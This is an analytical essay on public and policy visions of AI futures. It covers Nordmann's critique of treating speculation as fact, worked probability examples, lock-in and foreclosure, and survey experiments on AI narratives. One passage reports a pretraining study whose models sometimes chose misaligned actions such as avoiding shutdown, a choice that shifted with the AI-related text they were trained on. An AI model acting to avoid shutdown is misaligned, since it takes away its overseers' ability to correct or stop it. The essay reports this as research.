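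A question that people answer with "good" or "bad" can separate them into only two groups, however many futures they have in mind. It also leaves out most of the definition of a sociotechnical imaginary, since it doesn't mention a future society, who would run it, or whether anybody is trying to build it.

A better survey could describe several futures in a few sentences each and ask respondents which one they want, which one they expect, and which one they think most other people want. The last question matters because a vision can be popular without anyone knowing it, and people can go along with an unpopular one because they assume everyone else believes in it. The survey should ask an open question before showing the descriptions, so that they don't influence the answer.

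### The imagination gap

One difficulty with open questions is that many people have little to say about a good future. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half between October 2021 and April 2022 and half between October 2024 and February 2025. None studied STEM subjects or worked in IT. The students described a very negative and a positive future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately said what they expected.

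Students readily described negative futures, with uprisings, machine dictatorships and people who were no longer needed. About a third used a film as shorthand, including one who answered, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being prompted. Eight claimed that it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight still brought it up. Another student had never seen *The Terminator* but felt influenced by it.

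The positive futures were mostly short and close to the present. Robots would wash the dishes, homes would respond to voice commands, and healthcare would be "much better". Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and blame it on a shortage of stories about good futures. As a remedy, they suggest exercises such as backcasting, which works backwards from a future people want.

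The students' expectations were very different from what they could imagine. Most thought films exaggerated a real problem, and those who took the extreme scenarios seriously typically put them 100 to 200 years away. The students found a future of household convenience more achievable. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or similar tools and relied less on films, although some thought ChatGPT's fluency made the films seem more realistic.

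The gap seems real for these students, but the explanation is less certain. Disasters are easier to describe than contentment in any subject, and one student said that a future where everyone is happy offers less drama. Vicsek and Pinter didn't ask the students to imagine a good future without AI. If that had been equally hard, a lack of hopeful films about robots would be a poor explanation. The sample is also small, young and from one city, so it can't show how common the gap is.

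Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because the concerns resemble film plots. That would be a mistake, since a film's plot isn't evidence for or against what AI will do. A researcher can easily make the same mistake by assuming that a respondent who mentions *The Terminator* has no other basis for their fear.

### Where the groups agree and where they differ

The most widely shared picture is of AI as a helper that takes over dull work. Practitioners and students both described it, and the German and American "tool" visions are close to it. In the deliberative poll, the statement with the most approval overall was that chatbots save companies time and resources by automating tasks. But this picture includes hardly anything about who would own the machines or make the decisions, although an imaginary, by definition, requires some shared idea of social order.

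The groups had different concerns about social order. Many practitioners worried about corporate power, participants in the poll cared about consent and privacy, and British and American newspapers wrote about jobs and misinformation. The questions people were asked explain some of this difference, because people asked how chatbots should treat users have little reason to bring up who owns the data.

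The idea of an AI takeover is familiar to nearly everyone. Practitioners and students both mentioned *The Matrix*, and the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study in which all three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. Yet most of the practitioners who described a takeover expected something much better, and so did most of the students. People's familiarity with an imagined future is therefore poor evidence that they expect it, let alone want it.

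By contrast, the vision of a race between nations dominates the national strategies and appears among experts in all three countries that Richter and colleagues studied. But none of the practitioners' three continuums is about national rivalry, the students' main themes don't include it, and the surveys didn't ask about it. Citizens may well share this vision, but these studies are not good evidence that they do.

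The evidence is also badly matched by place and time. The 24 samples in the World Values Survey analysis don't include China, India, the UK or Germany, so nobody can use them to check whether the Chinese and Indian public share their newspapers' optimism. The practitioners gave their views before ChatGPT, and most of the World Values Survey respondents gave theirs at least five years later. A difference between the two groups could come from the date as easily as from the profession.

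Imaginaries could still be collective if people share assumptions that they never put into words, as in Taylor's account of social imaginaries. A student who struggles to describe a good future may still take for granted that AI will keep spreading. But a researcher who claims that people share such assumptions needs to show it, for example by asking people whether their country could decide against AI and seeing how many find the question absurd.

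Present evidence supports the claim that the American government and American industry share a vision of winning an AI race. A researcher would have to ask members of the public before claiming that Americans in general share it.

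## Detecting when an imagined future is treated as an actual one

How much people talk about a future or believe in it is not a reliable guide to whether it will happen. Philosophers have written more about treating a possible future as settled than about wrongly dismissing one, mainly in debates about nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules).

### From "if" to "then"

Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objected to how ethicists discussed brain implants, mind-reading machines and immortality. He called their mistake "foreshortening the conditional" and wrote that "an imagined future overwhelms the present" when it happens. A writer first suggests that some technology might be possible, then drops the "might" and names a consequence that people must deal with now.

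Nordmann gave several examples. If machines could connect directly to the brain, they would threaten the privacy of thought. If factories could assemble goods molecule by molecule within 20 to 50 years, governments would need to prepare for worldwide abundance and reorganise their economies. In his AI example, if machines become intelligent enough to act more and more on their own, lawmakers need to change the criminal code to hold machines responsible. He attributed this proposal to the futurologist Ian Pearson and many others.

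Nordmann's clearest example is life extension. He accepts that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can bring about immortality soon is already complicit in murder. A question about a world in which the treatment exists has become an accusation against people in this one, and a doubt about biology is treated as a moral failing. Anyone who accepts this version has to support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed.

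The only person Nordmann quotes here is Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who said he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing one by defeating ageing. De Grey was explaining why he valued the research, and he accused nobody in that remark. The foreshortened version is therefore partly Nordmann's own construction, though it shows how the step works.

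Nordmann credits Arie Rip, who studies technology and society, with another name for the mistake, the "reification of a possible future". To reify an idea is to treat it as if it were a thing.

Not every conditional sentence about the future leads to this error. Nordmann contrasts his examples with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current warming trends continue. Instead of working out an ethics for life under water, people who hear this warning first examine the "if", asking whether the trends will continue and whether anyone can stop them.

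### Credulity, wasted attention and unintelligible questions

Nordmann thinks foreshortening depends on credulity. He cites a 2006 *Guardian* article about a prediction that within 30 years people would live to 110 and routinely use brain implants. The journalist wrote that this was not at all far-fetched and was the most conservative of several scenarios that scientists were debating. She did not ask any cognitive scientists or medical researchers whether it was likely. Nordmann objects that the prediction seemed credible only because people were making it.

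Nordmann found a less obvious case in the draft minutes of a workshop on connecting brains to computers. In 2002, paralysed patients with implanted electrodes could transmit 2 bits of information a minute. Four years later they could transmit 40, or about five letters. According to the minutes, patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replied that picking out letters by concentrating and conveying thoughts as speech were different achievements, and that no trend led from one to the other. It is worth asking of any extrapolation whether the predicted achievement continues the measured trend. But the people at the workshop did state a rate and a date, which gave Nordmann something much more definite to dispute than the journalist's assurance.

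Credulous readers also confuse two kinds of possibility. Something is physically possible if it doesn't contradict the laws of nature, and technically possible if people can build it. Nordmann says many promises about nanotechnology rest on the assumption that whatever is physically possible is also technically possible. He compares this with Alasdair Urquhart's distinction between devices that people can physically construct and objects that exist only in mathematics. Urquhart's example of the latter was a machine that wins the imitation game by passing for a human in conversation. Chatbots can now do this, so anyone who calls something technically impossible should say whether they mean now or forever.

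Nordmann's next objection is that ethical attention is scarce and that people waste it on incredible futures. While ethicists discussed machines that people would control by thought, surgeons were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors and severe depression but can also alter a patient's mood. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) added that remote monitoring was likely to change how doctors and patients deal with each other, and that few ethicists had noticed. Neither paper measures how ethicists divided their time, so the claim of neglect rests on the impressions of people who knew the field. Oldenburg and Papyshev similarly complain that talk of inevitable superhuman machines moves AI governance away from present problems, but showing this would take evidence about what governments did.

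The last objection is that some questions about the future are unintelligible. Nordmann asks whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and wonders whether a crowd of them would start beating each other up. He argues that people can't step outside their own values to judge a transformed humanity. Instead, they break a person down into functions and ask for more of each, such as a longer life or a faster memory.

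This objection applies to fewer cases than the other two. It may work against visions in which AI changes what people are and what they want. But anyone can understand the question of who should pay when an AI agent takes money from the wrong bank account, or whether a machine could kill many people. Nordmann's own example, the question of criminal responsibility for machines, is also intelligible, whatever the answer.

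### When the critic makes the opposite mistake

A warning against credulity can go too far, as Nordmann's does with AI. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI "is making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Bostrom concluded that people should consider that someone might build intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accused him of treating two outcomes as equally likely just because neither was certain, and said this future "remains incredible".

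Bostrom had asked people only to consider a possibility, which can be worth doing even if its probability is well below 50 percent. Nordmann was right that Bostrom hadn't shown that engineers would succeed in building such machines, but that doesn't mean they would fail, and Nordmann offered no evidence that they would. The word "incredible" is also harder to defend now than it was then.

AI does fairly well on Nordmann's test for recognising a reasonable extrapolation. Near the end of *If and Then*, he says readers can look at the present, for example by checking whether the scenario is used to justify research that somebody is currently funding. Several of the world's richest companies now fund research with the stated aim of building AGI. Nordmann would still tell readers to question that aim instead of debating how plausible it is, but by his test they couldn't dismiss it as a distraction.

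### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how large both mistakes can be. Suppose the ministry in the tutor country publishes a paper stating that AI tutors will close the gap between rich and poor pupils by 2035. Five things have to happen. Engineers must build a tutor that teaches well, parliament must pay for it, schools must install it, poor pupils must use it as much as rich ones, and the gains must last until the final exams. Suppose each step has a probability of 0.7, given that all the earlier steps have happened. The chance of the whole chain is

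0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17.

The ministry's "will" implies a probability of 1, which is about six times too high. Readers could easily miss this because each step, checked on its own, is more likely than not.

Now suppose a sceptic does this calculation and calls the ministry's vision a fantasy. A chance of 0.17 is about the same as rolling a six with one die, which is hardly fantastic. The sceptic has also considered only one way of closing the gap. A charity might give tutors directly to poor families without involving parliament or the schools. If this second route has the same probability and is independent of the first, the chance that at least one of them works is

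1 − (0.83 × 0.83) ≈ 0.31.

Leaving out the charity makes the outcome look only slightly more than half as likely as it is. With four independent routes of this kind, the chance rises to about 0.52, so the gap is slightly more likely than not to close, even though each route would probably fail.

Real routes are seldom independent. The charity and the ministry both need engineers to build a good tutor, and if they share that step, the total probability falls slightly, from 0.31 to 0.30. If they share the first four steps and differ only in the last, it falls to 0.22. A reader should therefore ask which steps the routes share as well as how many routes there are.

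The number of steps matters too, because a sceptic can make almost any story look unlikely by splitting it into smaller steps. Ten steps at 0.7 each give an overall probability of only 0.03. But if the sceptic has just split each original step in two, each half should have a probability of about 0.84, and the overall probability stays at 0.17.

*From Nano to Quantum* (Shelley-Egan and De Jong, 2025) describes two related mistakes. People in the "novelty trap" stress what is new about a technology and overlook lessons from earlier cases. People in the "nothing-new trap" dismiss a development as a repeat of old concerns. Promoters can fall into both. They often announce a revolution, then say the technology is much like earlier ones when critics raise new risks. A company that tells investors its AI will transform civilisation but tells regulators it is ordinary software should have to explain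 which claim it believes.

### The case for speculating anyway

Several philosophers replied to Nordmann in *NanoEthics*, the journal that had published him. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (de Jong, 2025) reports that Rebecca Roache, in her 2008 reply, argued that ethical debate should not be limited to current technology. If ethicists wait until a problem is clearly coming, companies may already have sold the product and governments may have built their services around it. On this view, whether anyone should work on an issue depends on how much is at stake as well as how likely the issue is.

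Armin Grunwald took a middle position in a 2010 reply in *NanoEthics*. He argued that ethics relies on assumptions about the future, so someone has to examine how much knowledge supports them. He thought speculation could be useful as exploratory philosophy, as long as nobody mistook it for applied ethics, which advises people on actual decisions.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nordmann and Rip accept that speculation "is part of how ethics works". In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann accepts thought experiments because their users know that the premise is false, but he objects when the same story is treated as something to prepare for. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* defends speculation on the similar condition that researchers acknowledge when their work is speculative.

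*Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* asks whether the debate about what people might owe robots is too far removed from engineering, and reports that many philosophers regard robot rights as "unthinkable". David Gunkel, who has written a book on the subject, replies that ethicists should test the limits of existing moral positions and examine why an idea seems unthinkable. His argument is a good reason to discuss robot rights, but it doesn't show that robots will ever need them.

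### Improbable but grave outcomes

A more practical defence of speculation is that some outcomes are bad enough to prepare for even if they are unlikely. A 2007 book on nanoethics argues that the scenarios for advanced nanotechnology were disruptive enough to consider even if the technology was a remote possibility, because raising an irrelevant concern would do less harm than being unprepared.

Nordmann and Rip answer that this ignores how time spent on a remote problem is taken from other problems. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an accident that would kill a million people, and a separate problem that will certainly kill 1,000. The expected number of deaths from the accident is 10,000, so it looks ten times as important.

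But the choice of where to work should depend on how much difference the work would make. If a year's effort could halve the smaller problem, it would save 500 lives. If the accident is so poorly understood that the same effort would cut its probability only from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, it would save 100 lives on average, and Nordmann and Rip would be right. If the effort could cut the probability to 0.9 percent, it would save 1,000 on average, and they would be wrong. Both sides therefore need to say what anyone could usefully do about the accident now, because neither its size nor its remoteness is enough to settle the question.

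Some preparation can't wait, even when nobody knows when or whether a technology will be built. De Jong gives the example of large quantum computers, which could undermine the methods that now protect digital communications. Designing these computers to be adaptable won't fully remove the risk, because the threat comes from what they would be able to do.

She suggests matching the kind of ethics to the maturity of the technology, using NASA's nine-level scale. At levels 1 to 3, when scientists are still finding out whether something is feasible, she would mostly study the visions and assumptions around it. From level 4, when tests have shown that it can work, she would increasingly study its likely consequences. She also insists on treating different quantum technologies separately, because quantum sensing is much more advanced than quantum computing. The same advice would help with AI, since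 a chatbot that millions of pupils already use and a machine that could run a whole school are at different levels. But the scale doesn't measure how fast a technology is developing, and one that passes through several levels in a couple of years would leave little time to study its likely consequences.

Nordmann also answers the call for preparation in *The art and craft of anticipation*, where he distinguishes events that can happen in the world as people know it from the arrival of a new era. Firefighters can train for an airliner crashing into a nuclear power plant, and engineers can plan for rising seas, because both belong to the known world. Mind-reading machines fall outside it because they depend on breakthroughs that nobody has made. He also thinks that trying too hard to imagine the future makes people overlook what is already happening. His example is fracking, an old idea that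 surprised policymakers who expected new science to determine where energy would come from.

The distinction is hard to apply to AI. A program that writes software a little faster than last year's continues a trend, and one that can do all AI research would probably begin a new era, but engineers might get from the first to the second through many small improvements. Nordmann has the same problem with climate. He treats the sea level in a given year as knowable, but catastrophic climate change as impossible to anticipate. Yet climate models remain informative when the damage they predict becomes severe.

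### Four ways of using the future

Sergio Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, thinks Nordmann's criticisms are mostly sound but that he has too narrow an idea of anticipation. Nordmann treats it as an attempt to know what will happen. Urueña distinguishes four modes:

- *Predictivist* anticipation tries to establish what will happen or is likely to.
- *Strategic* anticipation fixes a future to reach or avoid and works out the steps.
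- *Exploratory* anticipation develops several plausible or desirable futures to widen the choice.
- *Critical-hermeneutic* anticipation interprets futures that people already believe in, asking who produced them and what they assume. ("Hermeneutic" means concerned with interpretation.)

He then tests them against three charges from Nordmann's work. These differ slightly from the objections of 2007, because Urueña replaces the one about unintelligible questions with a later charge, that anticipation gives people an illusion of control over history. This is how the charges turn out, with an example of each mode from the tutor country:

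| Mode | Example | Reifies a future | Distracts from the present | Gives an illusion of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictivist | The ministry predicts the tutors' effect on exam results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strategic | The ministry sets a goal for 2035 and plans back from it | Hard to avoid, because planners need a fixed goal | It can, if planners notice only what affects the goal | It can, unless they treat the goal as adjustable |
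| Exploratory | Parents, teachers and officials work out several futures | Less, if the futures really differ | Depends on how well they study the present | Less likely |
| Critical-hermeneutic | Researchers ask who wrote the ministry's vision, and why | No | No | No |

Urueña concludes that any exercise about the future should include the critical-hermeneutic mode, and notes that Nordmann recommends much the same thing under the name of vision assessment. The test is theoretical, and Urueña acknowledges that nobody can fully judge these modes without watching how people carry them out.

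Urueña is too hard on prediction. A ministry that puts the chance of success at 17 percent is making a prediction without treating the future as a fact. Reification comes from leaving out uncertainty, which a probability makes explicit. Urueña's objection works better against a single forecast with no probability, or against one that rests on an unstated assumption that politics and society will stay the same.

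None of the three charges applies to the critical-hermeneutic mode, because researchers working in it make no claim about what will happen. They can learn why a ministry believes in its tutors without learning whether the tutors will work. But a researcher who stops there may leave readers thinking that the vision only reflects somebody's interests. Urueña notices this danger, mentioning in a note that people may treat some futures, such as the effects of climate change, as too abstract.

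### Signs to look for in a text

The easiest sign to spot is a shift from "could" to "will". Nordmann found one in half a sentence by James Wilsdon of the think tank Demos, who wrote of enhancement technologies leaving "the pages of science fiction", first for laboratories and later for the market. Wilsdon does not ask whether this will happen. The shift can also take place over decades and across several writers. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, the statistician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that AI could improve itself repeatedly, and Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil later presented machines surpassing human intelligence as inevitable.

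A reader can check whether a text treats an imagined future as an actual one by underlining every verb about the future and then putting the missing condition back into the conclusion. "We must rewrite the criminal code" becomes "If machines come to act on their own, we must rewrite the criminal code." If the advice no longer sounds urgent, the urgency came from leaving out the condition. The check produces false alarms, because the "will" in a minister's speech may be a promise rather than a prediction.

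Missing dates and probabilities are another sign. Claims that AI will "eventually" replace teachers, or that it won't do so "any time soon", can never be proved wrong. It helps to ask the writers who make them what they expect by 2035 and how surprised they would be by the opposite. They should also say where any number they give comes from, since anyone can make one up.

Some claims about the future are supported only by repetition. A reader can check for this by following the references back to see whether they lead to a measurement, a trial or an argument. *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends scientific and technical publications as the most reliable guide to which AI systems are feasible, and warns that biased assumptions about feasibility distort decisions to promote or prevent a future. If the references lead only to speeches, newspaper articles and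 reports that cite each other, the claim has no more support than when someone first made it. Critics can add to the repetition. Nordmann and Rip observe that ethicists who discuss a promised technology make it seem more credible, which is why its keenest promoters are often the first to ask for an ethical debate. Agreement among experts still counts as evidence if they reached their views separately and can give their reasons.

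Some writers make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real possibility because it resembles fiction. A reader can check for this by deleting the words "science fiction" and the names of any films, then seeing what reasons are left. There may be a good one, such as a missing component that nobody knows how to build. If nothing is left, the writer has shown only where the idea is familiar from. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists slogans that show how far opinion can swing, from "AI is impossible" in 1972 to "AI will solve all problems" in 1999 and "AI may kill us all" in 2014. None of them, including the sceptical one, includes a date or a probability.

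### Trying the signs on two passages

Barkett quotes Sam Altman's statement that "the dawn of the Intelligence Age is a momentous development" with complex and very high-stakes challenges. Altman uses the present tense and treats the new age as already beginning, so the sentence has no "could" to change into a "will". This is partly justified, because hundreds of millions of people were using AI when he published the essay in September 2024. But the age he describes elsewhere in the essay includes superintelligence, which nobody had built.

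The sentence also gives no date or probability, though Altman gives a rough date elsewhere in the essay. He says there that superintelligence is possible within "a few thousand days", that it may take longer, and that he is confident of getting there. If a few thousand means 3,000, the date is the end of 2032. But he gives that date only for when superintelligence is possible, and gives none for the arrival he is confident about. Within a single sentence, he has moved from saying that superintelligence could arrive to saying that it will.

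Altman does fairly well on repetition because his reason is the record of deep learning so far, which readers can check. That record supports expecting better AI more strongly than it supports expecting a prosperous society, which depends on many further steps. He would avoid the foreshortening if he gave one probability for superintelligence by the end of 2032 and another for the benefits, assuming it arrives.

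*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) dismisses the fear that an armed, autonomous AI could wipe out humanity, giving it as an example of how "the dangers posed by AI are overestimated." The passage gives neither the estimate in question nor a correct one. If people put the chance at 20 percent and the right figure is 2 percent, they have overestimated it tenfold but still have good reason to prepare.

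The same work says that expectations about AI are "fundamentally shaped by fiction". That may be true of many people's expectations, but it isn't evidence about what an armed AI would do. It also fits badly with the work's own history, which traces the idea that machines could improve themselves beyond human control to Good, a statistician rather than a novelist. A better argument nearby is that progress in AI needs new algorithms and mathematics as well as faster computers. This is a reason to distrust forecasts based on computing power alone, but it doesn't show that the danger is small, because researchers are working on algorithms and mathematics too. For readers to be able to dispute the passage, it would need to give a probability, such as less than 1 percent by 2060, and name the step on the way to disaster that is supposed to fail.

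## Testing whether a shared vision has narrowed the options

A writer who treats an imagined future as fact can correct the mistake later, but a government may sign contracts and pass laws before anyone notices it. Many critics of AI visions think this is happening. They argue that a dominant vision removes alternatives from discussion, and that money and law then make the chosen path hard to leave.

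The claim that a shared vision has narrowed the options combines two claims, and each needs its own evidence. Foreclosure means that people stop considering some possible futures without anyone having argued against them. Lock-in means that past commitments make it hard to change course.

Suppose the ministry in the tutor country could also have helped poor pupils by making classes smaller. If officials worked out the cost and found it too high, they made an ordinary decision. If nobody worked out the cost because everyone assumed AI tutors were the future, the ministry foreclosed the option. If the ministry later wants smaller classes but can't afford to cancel its contract for the tutors, it is locked in. Foreclosure and lock-in can happen separately. Ministers may discuss smaller classes every week but be unable to pay for them, or never consider them even though the contract is about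 to expire.

### From promise to obligation

The usual account of how a shared vision narrows the options comes from the sociology of expectations. Bareis and Katzenbach quote Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who wrote in 1998 that an option can become a promise, then a requirement, and finally a necessity that technologists must work on and others must support.

In the tutor country, the company promises better mathematics results, so the ministry pays for a trial. Expectations "foster investment", as Mads Borup and colleagues put it in 2006. The company then has to deliver, so its engineers drop their other projects. Training colleges redesign their courses around the tutor and publishers print fewer textbooks, each expecting the others to adapt too. By then the minister's reputation also depends on the tutors. Van Lente and Rip wrote that shared expectations form a pattern "into which the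 actors themselves may be locked".

Bareis and Katzenbach apply this account to national AI strategies. They point out that a policy's supporters may want lock-in, since it means the policy has outlasted its critics. They also accept that anything from a patent dispute to the fall of a government can interrupt the process. The summary of their article overstates their evidence by claiming that government investments "yield a performative lock-in function". The evidence supports only the main text's weaker claim that these investments "might even lead to lock-in effects".

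A researcher testing for lock-in should look for obstacles to leaving, such as cancellation fees, retraining and laws that parliament would have to repeal. A large budget isn't enough evidence by itself. Suppose the tutors cost 20 million euros a year to run, and extra teachers would get the same results for 15 million. A ministry with no contract would hire the teachers and save 5 million a year. A ministry that had to pay 60 million to cancel a contract would need 12 years to earn back the fee, and few ministers will wait that long. The money already spent on installing the tutors doesn't affect the choice, because it is gone either way.

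### Predictions that change their own chances

A statement about the future is performative if it helps cause or prevent what it describes. If publishers believe a prediction that every school will use AI tutors by 2030 and stop printing textbooks, schools will have little choice but to use the tutors, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling. A warning can also be self-defeating. If a researcher warns that the tutors will leak pupils' records, parliament may pass a privacy law that prevents the leak, and people will probably later cite the absence of leaks as proof that the researcher was an alarmist.

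People with power over an outcome should be especially careful about predicting it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. In one, Senator Richard Blumenthal mentioned the experts who wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He chaired the subcommittee holding the hearing, so his doubt made a pause slightly less likely. Leach's conclusion that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider slowing AI down or limiting the companies' power is too strong, because in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework for AI law that included a licensing system for advanced models.

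If a prediction comes true after people have acted on it, it may have helped cause the outcome or it may simply have been right. To tell which, a researcher has to know what would have happened without the prediction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) were able to find this out in one unusual case. Language models learn from large amounts of text, including novels, news and research papers about AI that turns against people. Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a fairly small model from scratch, changing only the text about AI. They gave each version 4,174 scenarios with a choice between an aligned action, which respected what people wanted, and a misaligned one, such as avoiding being shut down. They had written training documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios, but none for the rest, so that they could see whether any effect would spread.

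| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The hopeful documents had by far the largest effect. The extra documents about misaligned AI made a small difference, and only in the scenarios they matched. After further training of the kind companies use to make models helpful and safe, the model trained on these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The experiment is therefore better evidence that hopeful stories about AI are self-fulfilling than that frightening ones are. Its results come from multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it can act.

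Finn (2026) writes in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* that stories about what AI might be shape what it becomes. An experiment by Tice and colleagues supports this for stories in the text that models learn from. Governments and investors also respond to stories, but the experiment doesn't measure how strongly.

### Why narrowing is hard to prove

The claim that a shared vision has narrowed the options is causal. It implies that people would have kept more options open if they had held a different vision, or none. Many researchers who study imaginaries use methods that weren't designed to show this. For example, the Harvard STS Program recommends interpretive comparisons, which don't necessarily look for general causes.

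Beck and colleagues show the difficulty with British and German energy policy. Both countries are liberal democracies that want electricity without carbon emissions, but Britain chose to revive nuclear power while Germany turned to renewables. They suggest that the contrast may come from what the state and society expect of each other in each country, in patterns that "transcend conventional causal analysis". But if the patterns are beyond causal analysis, they can't also be evidence that a vision caused something. A more ordinary explanation, found in their own table of national differences, is that British policy aims to maintain a nuclear industry with military uses. Germany has no nuclear weapons or nuclear submarines to maintain.

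A researcher can still collect evidence for or against narrowing. Early drafts are often the most useful documents for detecting foreclosure. For example, the first draft of the ministry's paper might compare AI tutors with smaller classes and free after-school lessons, while the published version compares only three brands of AI tutor. The minutes of the meetings in between may show that officials examined and rejected the other two ideas. If the ideas disappear with no recorded reason, foreclosure becomes a reasonable explanation.

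Budgets are better for showing lock-in. Funding that follows the vision is consistent with lock-in, but a good technology would attract funding too. The evidence is stronger if the ministry keeps paying for the tutors after they have failed their trials, or if officials admit in private that they would stop if they could.

Comparing places works best when there are many of them and they differ in little except their vision. A dozen school districts with similar budgets under the same law would be more informative than two countries. If the districts that embraced the tutors early were also the ones that never discussed smaller classes, the researcher would still need to check whether those districts had fewer teachers available to hire.

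Experiments deal with this problem by randomly assigning people to read different accounts of the future. Any later difference between the groups is very likely due to what they read. But an experiment lasts minutes, while people may live with a shared vision for years.

### What different stories about AI do to readers

Critics often complain that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* held this view in 2022. This is a claim about foreclosure, meaning that one imagined future keeps people from considering other concerns.

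*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants read five headlines about either AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points.

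In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

These results are evidence against distraction in individual readers. A parliament could still be distracted, because an afternoon it spends on superintelligence is one it can't spend on the surveillance of warehouse workers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators as an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction claim largely unsupported in the wider debate, since attention to present harms has held steady or grown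 alongside talk of extinction. That attention might have grown faster without the talk of extinction, but the people who make the distraction claim would need to show that.

Optimistic visions could narrow the options too, by making people feel that no one needs to intervene. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested this in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. Some participants read a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of automation and AI. The optimistic version promised new jobs and support for AI, the pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. In the control group, 64 percent of people wanted politicians to intervene. The statements changed this share as follows:

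| Statement | Change in the share wanting intervention | Change in the share mentioning job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |

The optimistic vision slightly reduced demand for intervention, but it didn't make people give up on particular policies. When participants chose from a list of nine, all three statements slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education.

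The optimistic and balanced statements also reduced people's willingness to sign a petition by about 3 percentage points, from 45 percent in the control group. The balanced statement's effect counts against the idea that describing more futures will make people more active. Only about 3 percent of participants signed a petition, so the experiment is better evidence about intentions than about political action.

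*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports another survey experiment, in which Americans who learned about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns became more likely to support halting its development. Even in the control group, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats supported a ban. The survey suggested the ban, so we don't know how many would have thought of it themselves.

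The main gap in these experiments is that they didn't ask people to come up with options themselves. Hoes and Gilardi asked for ratings, and Battiston and colleagues supplied a list of policies. A direct test of whether a vision narrows the options would have some people read that AGI is inevitable and others read that it depends on decisions nobody has made yet, then ask both groups to write down everything their country could do about AI. If the first group wrote shorter lists, or left out the option of stopping, the text would have narrowed the options they considered.

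### The evidence for narrowing in AI

The Senate hearings contain a good example of a missing option. Sam Altman told senators that OpenAI could release its technology gradually, giving people time to get used to it, or build something very powerful in secret and release it all at once. Leach observes that Altman took the existence of the technology as given and treated only how to release it as a choice.

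Leach also argues that senators adopted such ideas from the industry, but one of her examples doesn't fit. Senator Cory Booker compared AI to a genie out of its bottle in the first hearing, and William Dally of the chip company NVIDIA made the same comparison in the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) blames the vision of an AI race for weak regulation in the US and for international initiatives that amount to little more than statements of principle. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted America to beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". This framing may well have made regulation less likely. But Cruz mentioned the alternative and argued against it, so his opponents could answer him, as in ordinary politics. If the vision had stopped people from considering European-style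 rules, we would expect nobody to mention them.

Critics make a similar charge about superintelligence. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that technology leaders present it as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe, and that this draws attention and regulation towards hypothetical systems. O'Sullivan cites President Biden's 2023 executive order, whose strictest duties applied to the most powerful models, and the British government's AI Security Institute. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines 31 texts by prominent technology commentators and concludes that their assumptions about time leave less room for democratic decisions. But texts alone can't show that voters or governments stopped considering an option, and Biden's order is poor evidence of lock-in because Trump revoked it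 so easily.

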